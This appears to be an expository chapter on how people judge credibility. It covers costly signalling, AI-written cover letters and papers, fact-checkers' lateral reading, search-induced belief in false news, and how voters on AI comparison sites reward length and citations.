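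Confidence expressed nonverbally carries less of this risk. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) compared it with confidence expressed in words. In remarks published by the Mendoza College of Business, Meikle said that candidates who showed overconfidence nonverbally remained the most trusted even after observers learned of it. An upright posture, for example, is hard to prove wrong because it makes no specific claim.

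Other people can also raise a speaker's confidence without giving her more evidence. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe police officers who told a hesitant eyewitness that she had clearly picked the right suspect. Their feedback would make her more confident the next time anyone asked, and a jury might then hear an honest witness who was certain but mistaken.

Competition can have the same effect on a whole profession. In *Leadership & overconfidence*, Moore and Bazerman (2023) describe an "arms race" in which politicians try to appear more confident than their rivals. If voters reward confidence and seldom learn who was right, a candidate who admits doubt loses votes to one who does not.

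### When a cue costs more to fake

Confidence that risks a reputation is an example of a costly signal. The economist Michael Spence set out the general condition in 1973. A signal is informative if competent people find it worth the cost and incompetent people do not:

cost to the competent < value of being believed < cost to the incompetent

Suppose being believed is worth 10 to any author. Polishing a report costs a competent author 4, because she understands the subject and only has to write it up. It costs an incompetent author 15, because he first has to learn the subject or pay someone who knows it.

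| Value of being believed | Cost of polish | Competent author | Incompetent author | What polish tells the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 or 15 | Gains 6, so polishes | Would lose 5, so does not | The author is competent |
| 10 | 1 for everyone | Gains 9, so polishes | Gains 9, so polishes | Nothing |
| 20 | 4 or 15 | Gains 16, so polishes | Gains 5, so polishes | Nothing |

In the top row, a reader can infer competence from polish without understanding any of the report. When the cost falls to 1 for everyone, the reader can no longer infer anything from polish. Readers who notice will stop rewarding it, but authors may have to keep polishing because an unpolished report now looks odd. The bottom row shows that a signal can also fail when its cost hasn't fallen, because more is at stake.

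For polish to be good evidence, its cost must differ between the people the reader wants to tell apart. A high cost alone is not enough. If the cost were the same for everyone, either nobody would pay for polish (at a cost of 12) or everybody would (at 8). In the example, the cost differs between competent and incompetent authors, so polish does not protect the reader against a competent author who lies.

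Real signals are noisier than this, and a few incompetent authors always find an easy way to polish their work. The likelihood ratio is then high rather than infinite, and it falls towards 1 as polishing gets easier.

### What cheap writing did to cover letters

Language models let almost anyone produce polished writing with little effort, which gave economists an unusual chance to test the theory. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where freelancers apply for short tasks with a price and a brief written proposal. They used a language model to score 960,000 proposals from before the release of ChatGPT and a large sample of later ones. Scores ranged from 0 to 18 and depended mainly on how closely a proposal engaged with the particular job.

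Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as a price cut of about $26, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to favor these proposals, because freelancers who spent longer on a proposal wrote more tailored ones and were also more likely, once hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average proposal took only a minute and a half, but freelancers send many and win few jobs, so even this small amount of time was enough to discourage some of them.

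In April 2023 the website introduced a button that writes a proposal automatically. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. By 2024 a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher was worth $14.85, down from $25.67, and the score no longer predicted whether a freelancer would do the job well. The time a freelancer spent on the proposal still predicted this, but employers cannot see it. Among proposals written with the button, those that took longer scored lower.

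The proposals' scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer learn much about the freelancer from the difference.

To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and then removed the proposals. In the simulation, freelancers in the top fifth of ability were hired 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures assume that employers learn nothing from the writing, but real employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight.

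Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same button but used a different measure of tailoring, the keyword overlap between letters and job posts. After the button launched, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the button, because employers could not tell which letters had used it. The fall was larger among experienced employers, who may have noticed the change sooner.

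Employers instead relied more on a cue about the source, the freelancer's reputation score, which summarises past work on the website. The correlation between this score and replies rose by 22%. Reputation is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers have none, so they lose a way to compete with established freelancers.

Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed, though they call this result preliminary. It is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which the main change is who gets hired. However, both studies rely on the same website, so their agreement is weaker evidence about hiring in general than agreement across two separate markets would be.

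Some evidence also suggests that help with writing can be harmless. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and others in which older writing assistance that didn't use generative AI helped job seekers find work and left employers just as satisfied. If employers had been using good writing to judge ability, they should have been less satisfied with the people who got help. Galdin and Silbert's data suggest an explanation. Before ChatGPT, employers would pay for proposals tailored to their job but not, as far as the data show, for general qualities like correct English and a professional tone. Correcting someone's grammar may therefore make a letter easier to understand without removing any signal that employers relied on.

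### What it did to scientific papers

Scientists have long taken sophisticated writing as a rough sign of careful work. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). They measured how complex the writing was by sentence and word length, and used a statistical detector to identify abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. As a stand-in for quality, they used whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

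More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in papers without signs of AI help, but with a lower chance in papers that had them. This pattern held in all three collections of preprints, and reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference also followed it.

If writing became easier, that would explain why complexity stopped being a good sign, but not why it became a bad one. Perhaps scientists with weak results rely most on the model to embellish their findings. Or perhaps reviewers recognise the style and mark it down, in which case the papers may be no worse than others. The study cannot separate these explanations, because it measures reviewers' verdicts, not whether the findings are right. Its detector also misses scientists who edit the model's text heavily, and they may be the more careful ones.

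A reader who cannot tell which papers had AI help sees papers with and without it mixed together, so the value of complex writing as evidence depends on how many authors use a model. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on authors' reputations and institutions, as the employers on Freelancer.com did. That would hurt scientists who are not native English speakers, whose output seems to have gained the most from these tools.

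Screening for AI style does not work for long. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked word use in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The word "delve", which many readers came to associate with ChatGPT, was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the drop to newer models and to authors who had learned what readers were looking for. An editor who still searched for "delve" would mainly catch AI users who hadn't removed it and people who had chosen the word themselves.

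In most other respects, they found that scientific writing continued to follow its pre-2022 trends. For example, the use of technical terms had been rising for years in all five disciplines they studied, and it kept rising. This is compatible with the reversal in Kusumegi and colleagues' data, because the style of papers can largely follow earlier trends while becoming a less reliable sign of their quality.

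### Screening by form

If a paper's writing style is evidence of whether it is true, style should help to identify fraud. Markowitz and Hancock compared 253 papers that journals had retracted for fraudulent data with 253 others, matched by journal, year and topic where possible. The fraudulent papers were harder to read and used more jargon. A classifier using five such features sorted 57.2% of the papers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

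*Is writing style predictive of scientific fraud?* (Braud and Søgaard, 2017) got better results with simpler methods. Counting individual words gave 71.7%, and adding short sequences of words and grammatical patterns gave 76.0%. More abstract features, such as how the sentences connected into an argument, did not improve the result. Some of the informative words make sense, because fraudulent papers contained fewer comparisons. Many others were technical terms, which Braud and Søgaard suspect were informative only by chance, because the collection was small.

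Even 76% accuracy would be of little use to a journal. If the classifier is equally accurate on fraudulent and honest papers, it is about 3.2 times as likely to flag a fraudulent paper as an honest one (a likelihood ratio of 76/24). If one submission in a hundred is fraudulent, then among 10,000 submissions it would flag 76 of the 100 fraudulent papers and 2,376 of the honest ones, so about 97% of the flagged papers would be honest. The classifier was also trained on papers by people who got caught, and more skilful frauds may write differently. A flag might justify checking a paper's data, but not accusing anyone of fraud.

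Judging claims by their form is easier to defend when most of them are wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson regularly hears of supposed solutions to famous problems and cannot read them all. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, a 2008 blog post, he admits that an author's name affects whether he pays attention to a paper, but he sees a danger of elitism in this and lists only signs in the text. The first is that the authors did not use TeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use. He says this alone "catches at least 60% of wrong mathematical breakthroughs".

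The 60% figure is a quip, but taking it at face value shows why the test makes sense. Assume that one claimed breakthrough in a hundred is right, and that 2% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones lack TeX. A paper without TeX then has about one chance in 3,000 of being right, so a busy reader can reasonably put it aside. A paper with TeX has a 2.4% chance, which justifies reading a little further but gives little reason to believe the claim.

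TeX worked as a signal for the reason Spence gave, since professional mathematicians already knew it, while an amateur had to learn it to write the paper. Language models can now produce TeX on request, so its use is weaker evidence than it was in 2008, though its absence may still count against a paper.

Aaronson still looks for signs of this kind. In *The ”JVG algorithm” is crap* (2026), he explains that a supposed quantum method for factoring numbers is hopeless for large numbers because it would first have to compute and load exponentially many values. That objection is substantive and doesn't depend on the paper's appearance. For readers who know nothing about quantum algorithms, he adds that the paper appeared on Preprints.org instead of arXiv, where researchers in the field usually post. A commenter suggested another warning sign, that the inventors had named the algorithm after themselves.

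The way a claim is presented can mislead readers when the author is of a new kind. Experienced readers are wary of a supposed breakthrough that ignores earlier work, because its author probably does not know the field. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes an AI-written paper that improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed. The paper's proof depended on an argument it presented as new, but a mathematician named Miller and a collaborator had published that argument in 2016. The missing credit was a serious fault, but a reader who concluded from it that the mathematics was wrong would have rejected a real advance.

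## How do professional fact-checkers decide what to trust?

A reader who cannot tell from a page's presentation whether to trust it can look for evidence elsewhere, as professional fact-checkers do every day. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched three groups judge live websites: ten fact-checkers from well-regarded news and fact-checking organisations, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. Historians also examine sources for a living, though mostly printed documents in archives.

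Each session lasted about 45 minutes, and participants said what they were thinking as they worked. They could follow links, open new tabs and search the web, and the researchers repeatedly told them to work as they normally would.

### What the three groups did

One task used articles about bullying from two American organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians broke away from it in 2002 to protest the Academy's support for adoption by same-sex couples. The College has an estimated 200 to 500 members and no journal, but its website has an official-looking logo, and its article had an abstract, a doctor's name and ten references.

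Participants had up to five minutes for each site. The researchers gave two points for a specific, correct description of an organisation, one for a vague description and none for a wrong conclusion, such as calling the two equally trustworthy. For the College, the fact-checkers averaged 2 points, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. All ten fact-checkers thought the Academy more reliable. Five of the historians wavered between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

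Seven of the ten historians remarked on the College's references, and several said the references made them trust the site. Six were to journal articles, and the others included an online dictionary and two Yahoo News blogs. One student liked the College's name, its bullet points and section headings, and the absence of advertisements, and nine students never left the page.

One fact-checker left the article after eight seconds, searched for the College's name and read on Wikipedia why its founders had split from the Academy. When he returned to the article, he stopped at its statement that schools should not single out any group. He now thought this referred to gay pupils and pupils of colour, and said he would never have known that from the article alone.

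In another task, participants judged an article on minimumwage.com which argued that higher wages like Denmark's would raise food prices and reduce jobs. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a non-profit sponsor of nonpartisan research. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute, but neither website mentions this. All the fact-checkers traced the site to the firm, as did six historians and 40% of the students. Anyone who had not found the institute after five minutes got a hint that someone else was paying for the site, and up to three more minutes to look. Six historians and 80% of the students needed the hint.

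The last task began with a news report about a California lawsuit against teachers' job protections, brought on behalf of nine school students. The case had cost more than a million dollars, and participants had five minutes to find out who had paid. David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, had. This time the fact-checkers were the slowest. One student found Welch's name in 34 seconds on a partisan site created by a teachers' union, and accepted it. One fact-checker took 50 seconds to find it in Wikipedia and then confirmed it in the *Washington Post*. Both were right, but the scoring also rewarded using established sources and confirming what they found.

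| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the College (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Description of the Academy (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Time before leaving the College's page, among those who left | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Minimum-wage site, score before the hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Time to find the institute | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
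| Time to find the public relations firm, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Lawsuit, score (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Time to find who paid for the lawsuit | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

Ten people from each profession is a small sample, and Wineburg and McGrew warn that small samples exaggerate differences. Two of the historians worked much as the fact-checkers did. The observers and time limits may also have changed how people behaved, and the tasks suited people whose job is to vet material on a screen. On the first two tasks, however, the fact-checkers' lead over the other two groups was too large to attribute to chance.

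### How lateral reading works

Wineburg and McGrew compare the fact-checkers to hikers who take a compass bearing before they walk into an unfamiliar forest. On the web, "taking bearings" means finding out who is behind a page before reading it closely. Fact-checkers usually do this through lateral reading, quickly leaving an unfamiliar page to find out what independent sources say about it. The name comes from the row of open tabs across the top of the browser. The students and most of the historians read vertically instead, working down the page as they would with a printed document.

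One fact-checker's work on the minimum-wage site shows the steps. She glanced at the article, which was about Denmark, for six seconds and opened the "About" page, which named the Employment Policies Institute. She opened the institute's site in a new tab, read its bland self-description and said, "This is profoundly not helpful." A little over half a minute after she started, she searched for the institute's name. She skipped the first four results and chose an entry in SourceWatch, an online encyclopaedia of lobbying and public relations, which called the institute a front group. She followed the entry's citation to a National Public Radio story, searched it for the institute's name and learned that a *New York Times* reporter had visited the institute and seen no sign that it had an office. All this took little more than two minutes, and she had barely read the article.

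Skipping those four results is an example of what Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint, which means reading the search results before opening any of them. Each result shows a web address and a few lines of text. A fact-checker can often tell from these which pages come from the organisation itself, its opponents or a newspaper. In the lawsuit task, one fact-checker spent nearly 20 seconds on the results and skipped three affiliated with Welch's own organisation. Students often clicked on the first result.

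Lateral reading is simple, but it takes some knowledge of search engines and of who publishes what. One historian who tried it typed the site's name as "minimum wage.com", with a space and no quotation marks, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She added "conservative?", got no better results, and went back to reading the site.

Lateral reading mainly checks the source. The fact-checkers compared the institute's description of itself with independent accounts of it. They did not look up Danish wages or food prices, which the article may have reported correctly. They earned points for finding the sponsor, not for deciding whether the article was true. Knowing the sponsor is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show which statements are false.

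What reporters, encyclopaedia editors and critics write about a group is much better evidence than its logo or list of references. A front group can add those as easily as a real research institute can, but it has far less control over what others write about it. It can still pay specialists to push its own pages up the search results, which is one reason why click restraint helps.

Levy's objection to Goldman applies here too. The fact-checkers relied on sources they already trusted, namely Wikipedia, public radio and large newspapers, and a reader who trusts other outlets would consult those. But an organisation's supporters and opponents often agree about what it is. One historian who worked like the fact-checkers searched for the College and clicked on a headline from Breitbart, a right-wing news site, about the College's dismay at a ruling on same-sex marriage. He concluded that the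 College's site was heavily ideological. A regular Breitbart reader would have learned the same fact but might have trusted the College more because of it.

### Can people learn it?

In *Lateral reading*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added four one-hour lessons to an online nutrition course at an American state university. Students watched videos, evaluated web pages about nutrition and then saw a recording of a researcher evaluating the same pages. Before and after the lessons, 87 students took a test that included a website disputing the scientific consensus on climate change. A quick search would have shown that the site received money from fossil-fuel companies.

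Before the lessons, three of the 87 students consulted another website about it, and afterwards 67 did. The number who thought a ".org" address made a site legitimate fell from 23 to 7, and the number who took links as a sign of trustworthiness fell from 21 to 7. The average score on the whole test rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13.

But of the 67 students who read laterally, only 36 correctly questioned the site's credibility. The other 31 either decided it was credible or rejected it for irrelevant reasons. Apparently it is easier to teach students to open a new tab than to teach them to judge what they find there. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice.

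*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) did include a comparison group. Four instructors at an American public university taught fact-checking lessons to 136 students in some of their civics classes and the ordinary course to 94 students in others. The lessons covered four "moves": look for trusted coverage, find the original, investigate the source, and start again if the search isn't turning up anything useful. Afterwards, the students who had taken the lessons were more likely to read laterally and to judge online information correctly. Among them, those who had attempted more of the homework were more likely to have improved, though this may be because keener students do more homework. The final test came about two weeks after the last lesson, so it doesn't show whether the habit lasts.

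### When searching makes people believe false stories

Public campaigns often give simpler advice, which is to look a story up. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice in five experiments. In each one, searching made people more likely to believe false news.

In the first experiment, 3,006 Americans judged popular articles within 48 hours of publication. The researchers encouraged a random subset of participants to search online first. They classified each article by the most common verdict among six professional fact-checkers. People in the search group were 5.7 percentage points more likely than the others to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%.

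In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated a false article as false changed their answer to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it as true changed theirs to "false". The effect was about as large for articles judged three to six months after publication, when there had been time for fact-checks to appear, and for stories about Covid-19, which reliable outlets covered heavily.

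Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories, by 7.2 points in the first experiment. In that experiment, it seems mainly to have made people more willing to accept any story. The results are more worrying in the three experiments where people judged each article twice. Searching raised belief in false stories by 6.6 to 7.1 points but belief in true ones by only 2.1 to 4.7, so people probably became worse at telling them apart.

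To find out why, Aslett and colleagues used a browser plug-in in the last experiment to record people's first ten Google results. They graded the sites with scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate the reliability of news outlets. When people searched for information about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% when the article was true. Belief in false articles rose when at least a tenth of a person's results were unreliable, but not when the person saw only very reliable sites.

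That comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, because people chose their own search terms and those who got good results may have differed in other ways. People who saw only very reliable sites believed false articles about as often as people who had not searched at all, so even good results did not seem to correct the mistake.

The researchers attribute this to "data voids", which are topics or phrases that few reliable sites have written about. One false article warned that lockdowns and vaccine mandates were causing an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site, while none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" did. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of this gap comes from searches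 that returned the false article itself, but the figures were still 57% and 18% when it was excluded.

Aslett and colleagues call this "lazy searching" in *Do Your Own Research*, an earlier version of the paper. It cannot be the whole explanation, because only about 9% of searches used the headline or address. At the rates above, those searches would produce roughly a quarter of the results pages that contained an unreliable site.

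Unreliable sites also often reuse one another's stories, so finding a story on three of them may be no better evidence than finding it on one, as with Goldman's blind followers.

These results are compatible with Wineburg and McGrew's, because most people who look a story up do not search the way the fact-checkers did. The fact-checkers looked for who was behind a page, while people who paste in a headline are in effect checking who else has published the story. This is a weak check because an author who coins a phrase like "engineered famine" has considerable control over the results of a search for it. The historian who typed "minimum wage.com" ran into the same problem. Fact-checkers also choose among the results, so an unreliable site in the list does them less harm.

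The material was also different, because the organisations in Wineburg and McGrew's tasks had years of press coverage, while a two-day-old story has little. The difference in coverage cannot explain everything, since the effect of searching was still there months later. The two studies also measured different things, and a person could learn who runs a website but still misjudge its latest story.

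A more direct test would be to give such fresh stories to people trained in lateral reading. Aslett and colleagues say that teaching lateral reading is an interesting step that deserves further testing. The benefit of training would probably be smaller than the fact-checkers' results suggest, since 31 of Breakstone and colleagues' 67 lateral readers still misjudged the climate website or rejected it for a bad reason.

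Searching does not always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after an internet search, and the average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The low first rating suggests that they already doubted the videos, and they may have searched for reasons to reject them.

### Checking the claim itself

Professional fact-checkers also have to decide whether a particular statement is true, and knowing who made it is not enough. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents about how they had handled a recent claim.

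Fact-checkers look for primary sources, such as court documents, official statements, original footage or the person who seems to have started the claim. One Polish fact-checker said that for migration statistics his team would go to migration officials, and perhaps ask them for a statement, rather than cite a news report that cited them. Fact-checkers then examine the evidence itself. Another Polish fact-checker asks whether a dataset answers the question, covers the right period and rests on a sound method, and how much it has been changed since it was collected.

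One of the historians in the lawsuit task followed the same rule and went straight to the original court filing. He studied it for nearly three minutes, but it never mentioned Welch. A filing is excellent evidence of what the plaintiffs argued, but this one didn't show who paid them. Fact-checkers therefore have to work out what a document could show before they spend time on it.

Sometimes no document settles the matter. A Ukrainian journalist who could not verify a figure herself asked environmental experts whether it was realistic. This put her in much the same position as Goldman's novice, although she could choose the experts and question them.

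Several of the fact-checkers found it hard to say how they reach a verdict, and some spoke of instinct. Editors and colleagues provide a safeguard. In one Polish team, everyone has to agree before an article appears, and one member argued that this reduces bias because the team's members have different points of view. An American journalist recalled repeating the fact-check about seven times as a story went through drafts.

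Many claims are only partly true, so some organisations write their verdict in a sentence or more instead of using a label such as "half-true". Fact-checkers disagree about what to do when there isn't enough evidence to judge a claim. Some drop it, while others report that nobody can verify it, since readers may want to know that a popular belief has no good data behind it.

All ten stressed that readers should be able to repeat the work. They link to their sources and name the databases and tools they used, and one organisation avoids paid AI recognition tools so that readers can run the same tests. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) explains that the network's code also requires members to document their work well enough for others to replicate it. Four of the code's five commitments (fairness, open sources, open methods and open corrections)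 govern the process and not the verdict, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking.

A published method doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right. Until someone follows the steps, they are only a surface cue, like the accounts of checking that Chen and colleagues showed to AI judges. But publishing them gives every critic an easy way to expose a mistake, so a fact-checker who hadn't done the work would be taking a large risk. The fact-checkers also told Warren and colleagues that they turn a chaotic search into a clear argument, so readers can test the evidence it cites but may not learn what else the fact-checker saw and left out.

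### How fact-checkers use generative AI

Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, interviewed 29 fact-checkers whose organisations work in 41 countries. Some organisations only use existing chatbots, while others have built their own systems, including chatbots that check claims for the public. The fact-checkers described language models as assistants in work that people direct. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), which draws on the same interviews, lists typical uses as transcribing, summarising, gathering evidence and searching for earlier fact-checks.

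The problems fact-checkers reported with AI tools include invented sources, fluent but misleading answers, and poor performance in some languages. Fluency makes errors harder to notice, so fact-checkers treat an answer as a lead to follow up. An American journalist told Warren and colleagues that if a tool gave her sources, she would still click on each one to check whether it supported the answer. A Ukrainian fact-checker had asked ChatGPT many questions about her country's public figures and got wrong answers. Several others were more comfortable using such tools to summarise or search documents they already had.

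The fact-checkers were also wary of the confidence scores that many tools for detecting AI-made images attach to their verdicts. An Indian fact-checker said a high score made him more confident when he already suspected a fake, but a Polish fact-checker asked what the difference between 65 and 74 meant. Another Polish fact-checker said a score of 70% with no explanation would make him more sceptical. He wanted a reason for the doubt that he could check, for instance that the data came from a scientist with several retracted papers.

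The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries about their work in 2025. It found that 53.3% used AI tools routinely and 5.1% did not use AI at all, down from 20% a year earlier. Research was the most common use, at 77.4%, followed by translation at 55.5%. Most organisations (73%) expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, while 5.8% expected it to take the lead. They have a stake in that forecast. Cost may also lead some to automate more than they expect, since 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis.

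Generative AI also makes it harder to follow the rule that readers should be able to repeat a fact-checker's work. A chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time, and the source of an answer is often hard to trace. A fact-checker can avoid this problem by using the chatbot to find a document and then citing the document. If the chatbot's own summary or judgement affects the verdict, readers at least need to know that. In the network's survey, 40% of organisations said they tell readers when AI played a significant part in a fact-check, 4.6% said they do not, and most of the rest said the question did not apply to them.

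## What do people reward when they compare AI answers?

A fact-checker opens a chatbot's references before relying on its answer. Most people who compare AI answers don't routinely do this, yet companies use votes like theirs to rank models and train new ones. Researchers have analysed thousands of these votes to find out which kinds of answers people prefer.

### Separating the answer from its style

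Researchers usually turn the votes on Chatbot Arena and similar websites into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It uses the same formula as reward models, but gives each AI model a strength β instead of giving each answer a score r. The ranking uses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

A model may win because its answers are more accurate or because they are longer. To separate the two, researchers add a term for style:

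P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

Here z is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, put on a common scale. The coefficient γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. If two models win equally often overall, but each wins more often when its answer is longer, γ for length is positive.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a strength difference of 0.41. If A's answers are typically one unit longer and γ for length is 0.334, length accounts for most of that difference. The remaining 0.07 would give A only 52% of the votes if the answers were equally long.

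Longer answers may be more complete, which is a good reason to prefer them, so a positive γ does not prove that voters like length for its own sake. The size of one unit can also differ between datasets, so comparing the signs of coefficients from two websites is safer than comparing their exact values.

### Votes from the public

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study chatbots that search the web and cite what they find. For seven weeks in spring 2025, anyone could visit the researchers' website, ask two unnamed chatbots a question, read the answers with clickable citations, and vote. The researchers collected 12,652 votes.

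Voters tended to prefer longer answers (γ = 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209). The length coefficient fell to 0.156 for questions that asked for a single fact. Voters also slightly favoured answers that cited programming sites, blogs or social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. After reading some of the losing answers, the researchers suggested that Wikipedia's articles were often too broad for the question or unsuitable for current events. The fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study relied on Wikipedia for a different purpose, to find out who was behind a website.

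Miroyan and colleagues tested whether voters cared if citations supported the claims they were attached to. In a sample of about 780 conversations, a language model split each answer into claims and labelled each cited page as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Against an equally strong model, a model with a one-unit lead in supporting citations would win 57.1% of votes (coefficient 0.285), and one with the same lead in irrelevant citations would win 56.8% (coefficient 0.273). Contradicting citations had no significant effect. A model trained on such votes could therefore gain almost as much from irrelevant citations as from supporting ones.

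Many of the irrelevant citations were probably hard to spot without reading the cited page. Some led to a page on a related subject, and others accompanied a claim that went slightly beyond what the page said. Longer answers also have room for more citations of every kind, so voters who seemed to reward irrelevant citations may partly have been rewarding length.

Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons again and agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, leaving out ties, so the votes were not random. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who asked a question knows what they wanted, so some disagreement is expected. That argument is reasonable for recommendations, which depend on taste, but whether a page supports a claim does not depend on what the voter wanted.

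The researchers also adjusted the ranking for length, number of citations and type of source together. This brought the models' scores closer, especially among the top three Perplexity models. Much of the difference in votes between these models was therefore associated with features that voters could see without opening a link.

### Votes from researchers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set up a similar website, *SciArena*, for questions about scientific literature. In its first phase, the voters were 102 graduate students in fields from civil engineering to history. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers, had used AI tools to find literature and took an hour of training before voting. The dataset contains 20,832 votes.

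These voters were consistent. When a second researcher from a closely related field judged the same pair of answers, the two agreed 82% of the time. When researchers judged a pair again after at least two weeks, they repeated their first choice 94% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues had a language model compare the citations with the cited papers for a random sample of 3,000 votes. Supporting citations again helped an answer, but irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt it about as much.

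| Feature of an answer | Coefficient in Search Arena | Coefficient in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154, counted together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | Counted with irrelevant ones |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Expertise may explain this. A researcher who asks about her own field may already know the cited papers, and so can spot a bad citation without opening it. A member of the public who asks about an unfamiliar subject would have to follow the link. The hour of training may also have made the researchers more careful. Incentives could matter too, since a casual visitor loses nothing by voting after a glance, while someone who has trained for the task has shown at least some commitment to it.

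The two websites also presented answers differently. On SciArena, both models received the same 30 passages from scientific papers and wrote in plain text, and another language model then standardized the citation style. On Search Arena, each chatbot found its own web pages and could use headings and lists. When two answers look alike and draw on the same evidence, voters have fewer differences in style to reward and may pay more attention to whether each citation fits. This could also help explain why length mattered less on SciArena.

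The contrast may come partly from how the researchers counted citations. Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one group, so the negative coefficient could come mainly from the contradicting ones. The two teams also used different language models to label the citations, and citing a loosely related web page is a different kind of mistake from misreading a scientific paper.

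Both analyses are correlational, so they cannot show which of these differences matters most. A better test would show the same answers to researchers and to the public. Still, the SciArena result shows that votes can favour accurate citations over bad ones, at least under good conditions.

### Why more citations can help and hurt

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses 12,249 of the SciArena votes and finds that answers with more citations tended to get fewer votes. This at first seems to contradict SciArena's own analysis, in which they tended to get slightly more.

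The new analysis separates the number of citations from their diversity. If p_i is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i, the diversity is

D = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

An answer that cites one paper over and over has a diversity of 0. The measure rises as an answer spreads its citations over more papers.

| Answer | Number of citations | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Cites one paper eight times | 8 | 0 |
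| Cites four papers once each | 4 | 2 |
| Cites four papers twice each | 8 | 2 |
| Cites eight papers once each | 8 | 3 |

An answer that was one standard deviation further ahead of its rival in diversity was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win. The same lead in the number of citations made it 3.5 points less likely to win. The second figure holds diversity constant, so it largely describes what happens when an answer cites the same papers more often, as in the step from the second row of the table to the third. Readers may reasonably find such repetition tiresome. (AI judges that saw the same pairs favoured diversity more strongly than people did.)

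Separating out diversity does not fully explain the change of sign. Even an answer one standard deviation ahead in both respects would be about 1.7 points less likely to win. Hou and colleagues also held length and content constant, and found that voters rewarded answers for saying things the rival answer did not. An answer with more citations probably says more such things, so the simpler analysis would credit some of that reward to the citations.

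The choice of votes may also matter, because Hou and colleagues left out ties and every pair in which one answer had no citations. If voters care mostly about whether an answer has any citations, leaving out those pairs would make additional citations look less valuable.

The researchers found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a smaller dataset with 169 usable comparisons by PhD-level annotators. Diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, and the number of citations lowered it by 6.5. Citations that did not match the answer's reference list lowered it by 10.1 points. The direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size, because there were so few comparisons and all were between the same two models.

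### Experiments that change only the references

Votes cannot show whether people prefer answers with bad references because of the references or for other reasons. An experimenter can find out by adding references to an answer without changing its text.

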